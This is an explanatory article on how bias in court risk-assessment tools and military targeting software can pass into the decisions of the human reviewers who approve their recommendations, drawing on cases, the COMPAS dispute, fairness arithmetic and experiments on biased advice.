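# Human review of AI recommendations in courts and war: inherited bias and independent judgement

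## What a human reviewer of an AI recommendation does in court and in war

In human review of AI recommendations, software proposes a decision and a person can accept or reject it. Such software, called a decision-support system, gives the person a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Criminal courts, especially in the United States, use risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to miss court or be arrested again. Armed forces use decision-support systems to propose people, vehicles and buildings to attack.

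Institutions that use these systems stress that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). APPR, the organisation that supports one widely used court tool, gives the same assurance about judges and bail in *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

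### A bail hearing and a target approval

On 4 July 2017 San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old already on probation, for possessing a gun. Before his hearing a week later, a nonprofit working for the sheriff's office filled in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), nine questions about his age, charges and record. ABC7 News reported that the form had "no" under prior time served, although Mims had served three months in jail in San Mateo County. His score put him in the orange zone of the city's chart, which meant release with conditions. The correct answer would have added enough points to move him to the red zone, which meant no release, according to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*.

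When the judge asked for the prosecutor's position at the hearing, the prosecutor said he had reviewed the assessment and "It appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file". He asked only for frequent check-ins if Mims was released. The judge followed the recommendation. Five days later, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed a photographer, Edward French, at a viewpoint above the city, and French died of a gunshot wound. Both were sentenced to life for murder (San Francisco District Attorney, *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*).

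The judge also had Mims's rap sheet, the police record of his arrests and sentences, so she could have caught the mistake. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) quotes a Los Angeles prosecutor, Eric Siddall, who thought judges find it hard to go against a tool "couched in science" because they fear looking capricious. His explanation is a guess about this judge. The court declined to comment, and nobody knows what she would have done with a correct score. The case became famous because a release ended in a killing, and cases in which a judge holds someone for no good reason seldom make the news.

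In 2020, on an Army training ground in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps looked at the same images and approved the target. The system then sent a firing instruction to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

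Those soldiers had an easier task than the judge, because they had to recognise an object in a picture during an exercise on a range, whereas the judge had to forecast what a person would do. When the target is a person, wartime review can look much more like the bail hearing. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an openly fictional account, follows a man called Christo. Software rates him 7 out of 10 for likely membership of an enemy force, which is just enough to meet the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, contacts and movements, cannot read the posts in the original language, skips part of the evidence and confirms the rating. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, chose those details to make a case against such systems, so the story is not evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a reviewer would need time, a readable source and some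 fact from outside the system in order to disagree.

### From nine answers to a bail recommendation

The PSA's arithmetic is public. Each answer carries a number of points, and the points add up to three separate results. APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out which answers count towards which result:

| Input | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | yes | only if the current offence is violent |
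| Current violent offence | | | yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior felony conviction | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior violent conviction | | yes | yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | yes | yes | |
| Missed court longer ago | yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | yes | |

The totals for missing court and for new arrest become scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The total for violent arrest becomes a flag that is present or absent. Race and gender are not inputs. Mims's missing jail term belongs to the last row, so it could lower only his score for a new arrest.

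Local officials write a second table, which APPR calls a Release Conditions Matrix, to turn the three scores into recommended conditions of release. Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the PSA, uses a fixed formula instead. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the formula combines the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return with no money down. Some people pay cash bail and so avoid jail. Statisticians chose the points, while local officials chose how much risk justifies which condition, and this division matters for any later argument about bias.

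In Dane County, court staff look up the person's record online, calculate the scores and give the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes add facts about work, family and years in the community, and prosecutors sometimes add detail about the offence. The judge may accept, change or ignore the recommendation. Court commissioners in the county do depart from it. The formula recommended a signature bond in 57 per cent of cases, and commissioners ordered one in 71 per cent, according to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *PSA Visualizations* (2021).

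Most of this software is AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on court tools and found that most use older statistical methods. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, a commercial rival whose maker discloses little, also suggest something close to a weighted sum. The only tool in use that they could identify as advanced machine learning was at Pennsylvania's parole board. A more complex model may add little, because there are so few inputs and most are simple facts about age and record.

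### From sensor data to a list of targets

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, and lists the steps the corps rehearses in its exercises. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest by priority, assign them to firing units and fire. The software supports most of these steps and sends each request up the chain of command for approval.

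The Maven Smart System first merges many data feeds into one picture, a step called fusion. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, gives a figure of 179 separate data sources for US forces in the Middle East in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and mark each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user who selects a target gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

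Other systems rank the targets themselves. Lavender, an Israeli database of people in Gaza, gives each person a score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) give this description in *Stop Saying "AI"* and note that it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

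A judge who doubts a PSA score can check the nine answers against the rap sheet. Nobody can do the same with a detection that a neural network has drawn from video, or with a score built from thousands of phone records. A military reviewer has to look for independent evidence, and much of that may be on the same screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a US planning process with several reviewers, in which intelligence staff build the target database and the lists of protected sites, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. Each of them works from what the last one passed on. Having several reviewers is a safeguard if they check that work, but if each assumes that someone earlier did, they pass the error along, much as happened when the San Francisco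 prosecutor treated the assessment as a full account of his own file.

### Three jobs called human oversight

The judge and the soldiers in North Carolina decided each case with advice from an AI. In this arrangement, nothing happens until a person acts, and that person can ask for more information first.

Supervising a system that acts unless someone stops it is different from reviewing a recommendation. The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Some of these weapons let a human supervisor call off an attack. The attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas a judge has to act before anyone is released. A court equivalent would be a rule that released every defendant with a low risk score unless a judge objected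 within an hour.

Auditing means checking a system's work across many cases without deciding any of them. APPR (2022) requires courts that use the PSA to run continuing quality checks, and bans scoring by hand because people make arithmetic mistakes. These checks can be very small. In San Francisco, sheriff's staff reviewed 22 assessments and put their accuracy at 98 per cent. The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) objected that the nonprofit had completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, which made the sample 0.27 per cent of the total and the margin of error about 20 points. Even a large audit like this would show only whether staff entered the facts correctly. Testing whether the points themselves are unfair to some group requires outcomes for many people, which a single hearing cannot supply.

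Nominal review is human approval given without the time, information or authority to reach a different decision. Officials can still describe such a process as case-by-case decision-making. Pressure for speed can make review nominal. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour. Spread evenly over 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds for each decision. Real cells do not divide the work evenly, and some targets need little thought, but an average of about 72 seconds leaves little time for a doubtful case.

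### Bias, error and the question of whose mistake it is

Bias is systematic error, in one direction or against one group. One slip on one form is random error, but the mistake in Mims's case may have been part of a pattern. The head of the nonprofit promised to retrain staff on how jail sentences appear on rap sheets, and a spokesman for the district attorney told NPR, whose report WGBH carried, that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions". Staff who tend to overlook jail terms will push scores down and never up, and a judge who follows those scores will also err towards release. This is inherited bias, a systematic error in a human decision caused by exposure to a biased recommendation.

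People can misuse a recommendation in two opposite ways. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. Neither can be identified from a single case. A judge who has seen hundreds of sound scores may be right to trust the next one, even if it turns out to be wrong. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the recommendation, may reflect aversion or good sense.

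Errors also differ in kind. Ben-Michael and colleagues sort bail decisions by what the person would do if released on a signature bond, and the same grid fits a decision to attack:

| | The person would miss court or be rearrested; the target is lawful | The person would return and stay out of trouble; the target is not lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash bail, or strike** | True positive | False positive: needless bail, or an attack on a civilian |
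| **Release, or hold fire** | False negative: a missed hearing or new arrest, or a lawful target missed | True negative |

The two errors rarely matter equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a false negative at 1 and let the loss from a false positive, *c*, vary. If *p* is the chance that the person will miss court or be rearrested if released, and correct decisions carry no loss, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c* for bail and *p* for release. Bail is therefore the better choice only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Someone who thinks needless bail is as bad as a new offence should require a risk above 50 per cent. Someone who thinks it a quarter as bad should set bail at anything above 20 per cent. Data cannot settle which of them is right, so a judge may agree with every number in a recommendation and still reject it because of a difference in values.

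A judge and a tool can also disagree about facts because they draw on different information. In the scheme that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use, a tool predicts from recorded facts alone, such as age and convictions. A judge has those facts and also sees things that no database holds, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but tiredness or a defendant's manner can add noise to the judge's assessment. An analyst with a drone feed and local knowledge is in much the same position. Independent judgement, a reviewer's own assessment of the case, adds value when it corrects more of the system's errors than it introduces. In both settings, the question is whose errors remain in the decision after a person signs off on a recommendation.

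## How bias enters a risk score or a target recommendation

A reviewer can correct a recommendation only if something in the case reveals the error, which depends on how the error arose. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) trace bias to the society the data describe, the choices developers make, and the conditions of use. Bias enters court tools from the same sources.

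### Labels that measure something else

Developers build a risk assessment instrument from records of past defendants, each labelled with how the case turned out. Courts want to know whether the person committed another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested them again. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders.

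A common remedy is to predict only arrests for violence, because police have less discretion over those. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by counting how many violent crimes reported in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016 led to an arrest. They included only crimes with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. Once they allowed for differences between states, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and White offenders. For robbery and assault, White offenders had the higher rate, largely because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests per crime. A tool trained on those arrests could therefore understate the risk of some Black defendants, whereas the usual worry is that it would overstate it. The direction of the racial gap also changed with the set of crimes examined, so no single correction would fix it. Dyevre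 and Shahvaroughi put more trust in missed court dates, which a court records however heavily police patrol a neighbourhood.

This problem is harder for armed forces. They may lawfully attack combatants and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, but no sensor records that status when fighters wear no uniform. A score such as Lavender's can at best measure how likely someone is to belong to an armed group, whose members may include legally protected medics. The examples a system learns from may also be only earlier suspicions. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) warns that developers could build in the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist.

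### Data that leave people out, or count them too often

COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rates defendants from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, 61.2 per cent of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). The maker sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Men made up 81 per cent of one of ProPublica's samples, and a formula fitted to a mostly male population can easily overstate women's risk.

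Court data also leave out what detained people would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Developers can fill the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who have similar records, but the judge may have detained the others for a reason missing from those records.

A group can also appear in the records too often. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses a simplified model in which two groups are equally likely to commit violence, but police have recorded more charges and convictions among the harmless members of one. A tool that adds up these entries will flag more harmless people in that group, so its flags will be correct less often for that group. The difference is sixfold in his illustration, but he chose the numbers to show the mechanism and did not estimate them from court records. Blanchard and Bruun describe a military equivalent,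 where a dataset can list every past target in a region correctly and still mislead if forces watched some districts more closely and so found more targets there.

In war, missing data can distort software's estimates of how many civilians are near a target. If the training images include few people in wheelchairs, the software may not detect them, and the commander will underestimate the harm to civilians. Experts at a workshop that informed SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) raised a similar worry that a system trained to recognise two raised arms as surrender could miss other local ways of surrendering. Examples of surrender are also rare in any dataset.

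### Proxies for group membership

Court tools leave out race, but other inputs can carry much of the same information. For example, most tools use age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than White defendants.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests how closely COMPAS scores track age and race as well as rearrest. It uses the AUC ("area under the curve"), which for rearrest is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than one who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. COMPAS scores had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so they sort people by age and race almost as well as by rearrest. This alone does not prove that the scores are unfair, because any score that predicts arrest will partly follow age if young people are arrested more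 often. But it does show that leaving race off the form doesn't ensure that scores are similar across races.

Military proxies can be cruder. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. A group of men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. If software uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present, it leaves out people without phones.

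### The choice of threshold

A score becomes a recommendation only when someone picks a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who will reoffend and wrongly flags more of those who will not. Where to set it depends on how bad each error is. The cut-off can also change the gap between groups. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to have a COMPAS score of 5 or above, which it counted as higher risk. With a cut-off of 8, they were three times as likely to be flagged.

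Rare outcomes are hard to flag reliably at any cut-off. Pollanen measures a flag by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to mark someone who is later arrested for violence than someone who is not. If 3 per cent of released defendants have a violent arrest, the ratio must be at least 32 for the flag to be right half the time. He estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. At a ratio of 4, the flag would be right 11 per cent of the time, and a court would have to hold about nine flagged people to prevent one violent arrest. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves everyone in the same order.

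The 50 per cent threshold is only Pollanen's benchmark, and a court could reasonably act on a smaller risk of serious violence. But 11 per cent is below even the 20 per cent threshold that follows if a court treats needless bail as a quarter as bad as a new offence.

The same arithmetic applies to a search for fighters in a large civilian population. If 2 per cent of the people in a district were fighters, software would have to flag fighters at 49 times the rate it flagged civilians for half its flags to be right. If commanders lowered the cut-off to get more targets, a larger share of the people flagged would usually be civilians.

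### Old records and unfamiliar conditions

The PSA gives less weight to missed court dates after two years, but it counts old convictions in full, even against someone who has since changed. In war, conditions can change within weeks. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, and civilians' patterns of movement change too. Software that relies on pre-war data will miss both changes. Old target records can also fail to show that a building's use has changed, a danger that drew wide attention after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

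Even current data may come from a different setting than the one where the system is used. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-detection tool trained on data from the countryside and then used in a city. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began as an aid for the campaign against ISIS. Bode and Bhila ask what that origin means for its use against other people.

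Courts also use risk tools outside the places where they were developed. Pollanen gives violent rearrest rates of up to 5 per cent in some places and often below 2 per cent in New York City. The same flag, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would be right about 17 per cent of the time at the higher rate and less than 8 per cent at the lower one. Local testing would reveal this, but a 2013 review of 19 US instruments, described by ProPublica, found that most had been tested for validity in only one or two American studies, often by their developers. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, took a similar complaint about untested tools to the Supreme Court of Canada.

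### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about bias in a court tool began in May 2016, when ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published its analysis of COMPAS. Florida's open-records law had allowed its reporters to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For 7,214 defendants, with scores of 5 and above counted as higher risk, they found:

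| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its conclusion on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, and White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been labelled lower risk.

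Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, used the same data in its *Response to ProPublica* but relied on the third row to reject the finding of racial bias. If a higher-risk score is correct about equally often for both groups, a judge can read it the same way for any defendant. Other critics of ProPublica made a related point about calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Both sides had their basic figures right but disagreed about which figures show whether a tool is fair.

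Barenstein (2019), however, found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers the share of people scored as higher risk who reoffended, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The argument continued in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which examines a different question from those the two sides raised in 2016, namely whether people who differ in race but are otherwise alike get different scores. It estimates that Black defendants' scores are 12 to 19 per cent higher than those of comparable people, depending on the method. ProPublica's own analysis also found higher scores for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending.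 Such estimates depend on how fully the data cover the other factors that affect a score.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands usually cannot both be met. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B will reoffend. A tool catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it labels high-risk in each group do reoffend.

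| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 150 |
| All high-risk labels (60% of them right) | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 100 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| **False positive rate** | **200 of 500 = 40%** | **100 of 750 = 13%** |

The tool treats both groups alike by Northpointe's standard. By ProPublica's, a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get a high-risk label. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result for any numbers:

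False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Here *p* is the group's reoffending rate, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *s* is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If *v* and *s* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the Broward data she used, *p* was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants.

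Equal error rates also have a drawback, because they can make a label less reliable for one group than for the other. Suppose another tool catches 60 per cent of reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 per cent of everyone else in each group. In group B it would label 150 reoffenders and 300 people who would not reoffend, so only a third of its labels would be right, compared with 60 per cent in group A. A judge would then need to know a defendant's group to know what "high risk" meant. A tool can have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

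This result does not clear COMPAS of bias, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. It takes reoffending rates as given, but in practice those rates are measured by arrests. If heavier policing of one group produced part of the gap in arrest rates, a tool could pass Northpointe's test and still overstate how much crime that group commits. Fogliato and colleagues make this objection to much of the research that followed the dispute.

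### How accurate the court tools are

Most validation studies report AUC because it does not depend on a cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two systematic reviews. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82 for nine tools used in sentencing, narrowing to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The tools typically rank people better than chance, but when comparing someone who has the predicted outcome, such as rearrest, with someone who does not, they score the wrong person higher about three times in ten.

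Desmarais and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy across racial groups in 11 studies, although three reported lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that this research mostly uses the kind of measure Northpointe used, and that comparing false positive rates might have given a different answer. A good average AUC is also weak evidence about whether a particular flag is correct. COMPAS could rank risk about equally well among Black and White defendants in Broward County and still make the unequal errors that ProPublica found.

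### What is known about group bias in military systems

No military system has been examined the way COMPAS was. Bode and Bhila note that armed forces disclose nothing about the datasets behind their targeting software or the assumptions in them. Blanchard and Bruun call the consequences of bias in military AI a relatively underexplored topic. SIPRI's 2025 report drew on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The examples of the wheelchair user, the prepaid phone and the hunting party come from similar reasoning about hypothetical cases, and none is an error measured in a system that an army has used.

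Civilian face-recognition systems have performed worse on darker skin. Researchers have also studied how armed forces treated men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets, well before the current software existed. Software trained on such decisions will probably repeat them. This evidence does not show how often that happens, which groups suffer most, or whether the software is more biased than the analysts it assists. In *Falling under the radar*, a talk for an event held by the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, Bode (2024) argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so better data alone would not remove it.

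Armed forces also get little feedback on their targeting errors. When a court releases someone, later records show whether that person returned to court and whether police arrested them again, so the outcome is missing only for people the court held. In war, the outcome may be missing both for people who were attacked and for people who were not. An air strike can destroy the evidence of who the dead were, and investigators may be unable to reach the site. If the attacker then records everyone killed as a fighter, a false positive enters the data as a success. Militaries seldom follow up on people the software passed over, unless those people later attack.

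Errors can then reinforce themselves. Bode and Bhila describe a system that repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood. If nobody corrects those flags, they become data for later decisions and make the next person from that neighbourhood look more suspicious. A review after each use could stop this, but only if it uses evidence from outside the system.

### What a reviewer of one case could notice

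Reviewers can spot some of these errors in the individual file. A judge with the defendant's criminal record can find a missing jail term or see that a conviction is 20 years old. An analyst who knows the area may recognise a hunting party, or know that the local farm workers all use prepaid phones. Someone watching the video may see a person in a wheelchair whom the software did not mark. Reviewers can also ask whether anyone has tested the tool in that place and on similar people.

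Other biases appear only across many cases. A reviewer cannot tell from a single file that arrest records exaggerate one group's offending, that one group has three times the false positive rate of another, or that most violence flags are wrong. Judges cannot reliably learn this from experience either, because they rarely find out what happened to everyone released and can never find out what the people held would have done. Finding these biases requires an audit with outcomes for thousands of people, which an army at war usually cannot assemble, although a county can.

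A reviewer who shares the system's assumptions can miss an error even when it is visible in the file. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl considers software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It might flag a civilian whose disability gives them an unusual gait. The reviewer could see the walk on the screen, but if it looks suspicious to them too, they will take the flag as confirmation.

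## How a biased recommendation changes the human decision

A reviewer inherits bias when a biased recommendation causes an error that they would not have made if they had judged the same case without it. A reviewer can therefore agree with a biased system without inheriting its bias. For example, someone who already thinks a disabled person's walk looks suspicious did not get that error from the software that flagged it.

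### Inheritance, prejudice and shared records

Suppose a judge sets cash bail for Black defendants more often than for White defendants in similar cases, and a risk tool's recommendations show the same disparity. The tool may have influenced the judge, or the judge may have been prejudiced before the court bought it. The judge and the tool may also have learned from the same policing. A judge who has spent twenty years seeing who gets rearrested can form the same skewed view as a tool built on arrest records, without ever reading a score. The court file would look the same in each case, and in a real courtroom the causes probably mix.

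Researchers separate the effect of a biased recommendation from the effects of people's own prejudice and past experience by randomly choosing who sees the recommendation. Prejudice and past experience should then be about equally common in both groups, so a difference between the groups' decisions comes from the recommendation. Researchers also need to know which way the recommendation is biased and check that decisions shifted in that direction.

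Inherited bias can occur without automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. A judge may give a tool exactly the weight its overall accuracy deserves and still adopt its bias against one group. Someone who relies too heavily on a system with random errors will make more mistakes, but they will not disproportionately affect any group.

### An illustrative model

This example uses invented numbers to show how much of a system's bias can reach the final decision. It covers only harmless people, meaning defendants who would return to court and stay out of trouble, or people who are not lawful targets. Working alone, the reviewer would wrongly flag a share *h* of them, which is 20 per cent in each of two groups, so the reviewer has no bias between the groups. The system wrongly flags a share *a*, which is 15 per cent in group A and 35 per cent in group B. When the reviewer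 and the system disagree, the chance that the reviewer switches to the system's answer is *s*, which is 30 per cent.

Out of 1,000 harmless people in group B, the system flags 350 and the reviewer, alone, would flag 200. If their errors are independent, 70 people are on both lists. Another 130 are on the reviewer's list only, and the reviewer drops 30 per cent of them on seeing that the system disagrees, which leaves 91. The remaining 280 are on the system's list only, and the reviewer goes along with 30 per cent of those, or 84. The total is 245, or 24.5 per cent. The general formula is:

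Final false positive rate = *h* + *s* × (*a* − *h*)

| Wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone (*h*) | 20% | 20% | none |
| System (*a*) | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Reviewer with the system's advice (*s* = 0.3) | 18.5% | 24.5% | 6 points |

A reviewer whose own judgements show no gap between the groups therefore passes on 30 per cent of the system's gap. Group A does slightly better than it would have without the software, and group B does worse.

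If the reviewer does have a gap, the final gap is (1 − *s*) times the reviewer's gap plus *s* times the system's. When *s* is 0.3, a reviewer with a 20-point gap who takes advice from a system with none ends up with a 14-point gap, so advice can also make decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a child protection trial where some teams could see an algorithm's risk score for a child and others could not. Among children with low scores, the tool reduced racial disparities in a measure of later harm.

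The result changes if reviewers respond differently to the two groups. If they switch in 30 per cent of disagreements about group A but 50 per cent of those about group B, group B's rate rises to 27.5 per cent and the gap to 9 points. Unequal switching can also create a gap where neither the reviewer nor the system had one. If the system wrongly flagged 35 per cent of both groups, the same reviewer would end with 24.5 per cent for group A and 27.5 per cent for group B.

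If the reviewer switches equally readily in both directions, overlap between the reviewer's errors and the system's changes how often the reviewer overrides the system but not the final error rate. Suppose that in group B every harmless person whom the reviewer would flag is also on the system's list. Then 200 people are on both lists and 150 are on the system's only, and the reviewer accepts the system's flag for 45 of those 150. The total is again 245. But the reviewer overrides the system for only 105 of the 1,000 people, compared with 287 when the errors are independent. Anyone who judged deference by counting overrides would therefore think the reviewer with overlapping errors was far more deferential.

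The overlap between human and system errors matters when people switch more readily in one direction. For example, a cautious official might accept half of the system's warnings but only a tenth of its reassurances. The final error rate in group B would then be 32.7 per cent if the errors are independent and 27.5 per cent if they overlap completely.

The model is greatly simplified, in that it gives every reviewer the same chance of switching in every case. Real reviewers are presumably less likely to switch when the answer seems obvious.

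### Biased advice about emergency calls

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested nearly the same situation as the one in the table. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

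One group of participants decided without advice. The others had advice from a language model, which the researchers had either trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men or left unbiased. Some of these participants read a recommendation to call for police or medical help, while others saw only whether the model had flagged a risk of violence.

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, but both groups did when given biased recommendations. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. Odds 1.54 times as high would raise a 30 per cent chance of a police call to about 40 per cent. The corresponding figures for non-experts were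 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience gave no clear protection against the bias.

Biased flags had no detectable effect of this kind. Clinicians followed the even-handed model's flags to some extent but ignored the biased model's. The researchers suggest this may be because the biased model indicated a need for police implausibly often. The result is encouraging for tools that report a risk without recommending an action, although the Dane County printout gives judges both the scores and a recommendation. The evidence that flags are safe is weaker than the evidence that recommendations are unsafe. For clinicians judging African-American men, the plausible range for the effect of biased flags is 0.76 to 1.65, which overlaps heavily with the range for biased recommendations, 1.06 to 2.25.

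Adam and colleagues also question whether people were unbiased to begin with. The summaries stated race outright, which may have put people on their guard, and a name or an accent might have brought out prejudices that the unaided group did not show. Such hidden prejudice would not explain why biased recommendations made the difference between groups larger.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

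The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

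About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants in the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

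Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men and disfavoured Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men that they showed when working alone, but it did not reduce bias by nationality. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one.

The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the favoured applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by following the advice every time. Yet the AI's small influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender bias. In the model, a small *s* can still matter if the system's gap is large, so a court or an army cannot infer from frequent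 overrides that its reviewers are free of the system's influence.

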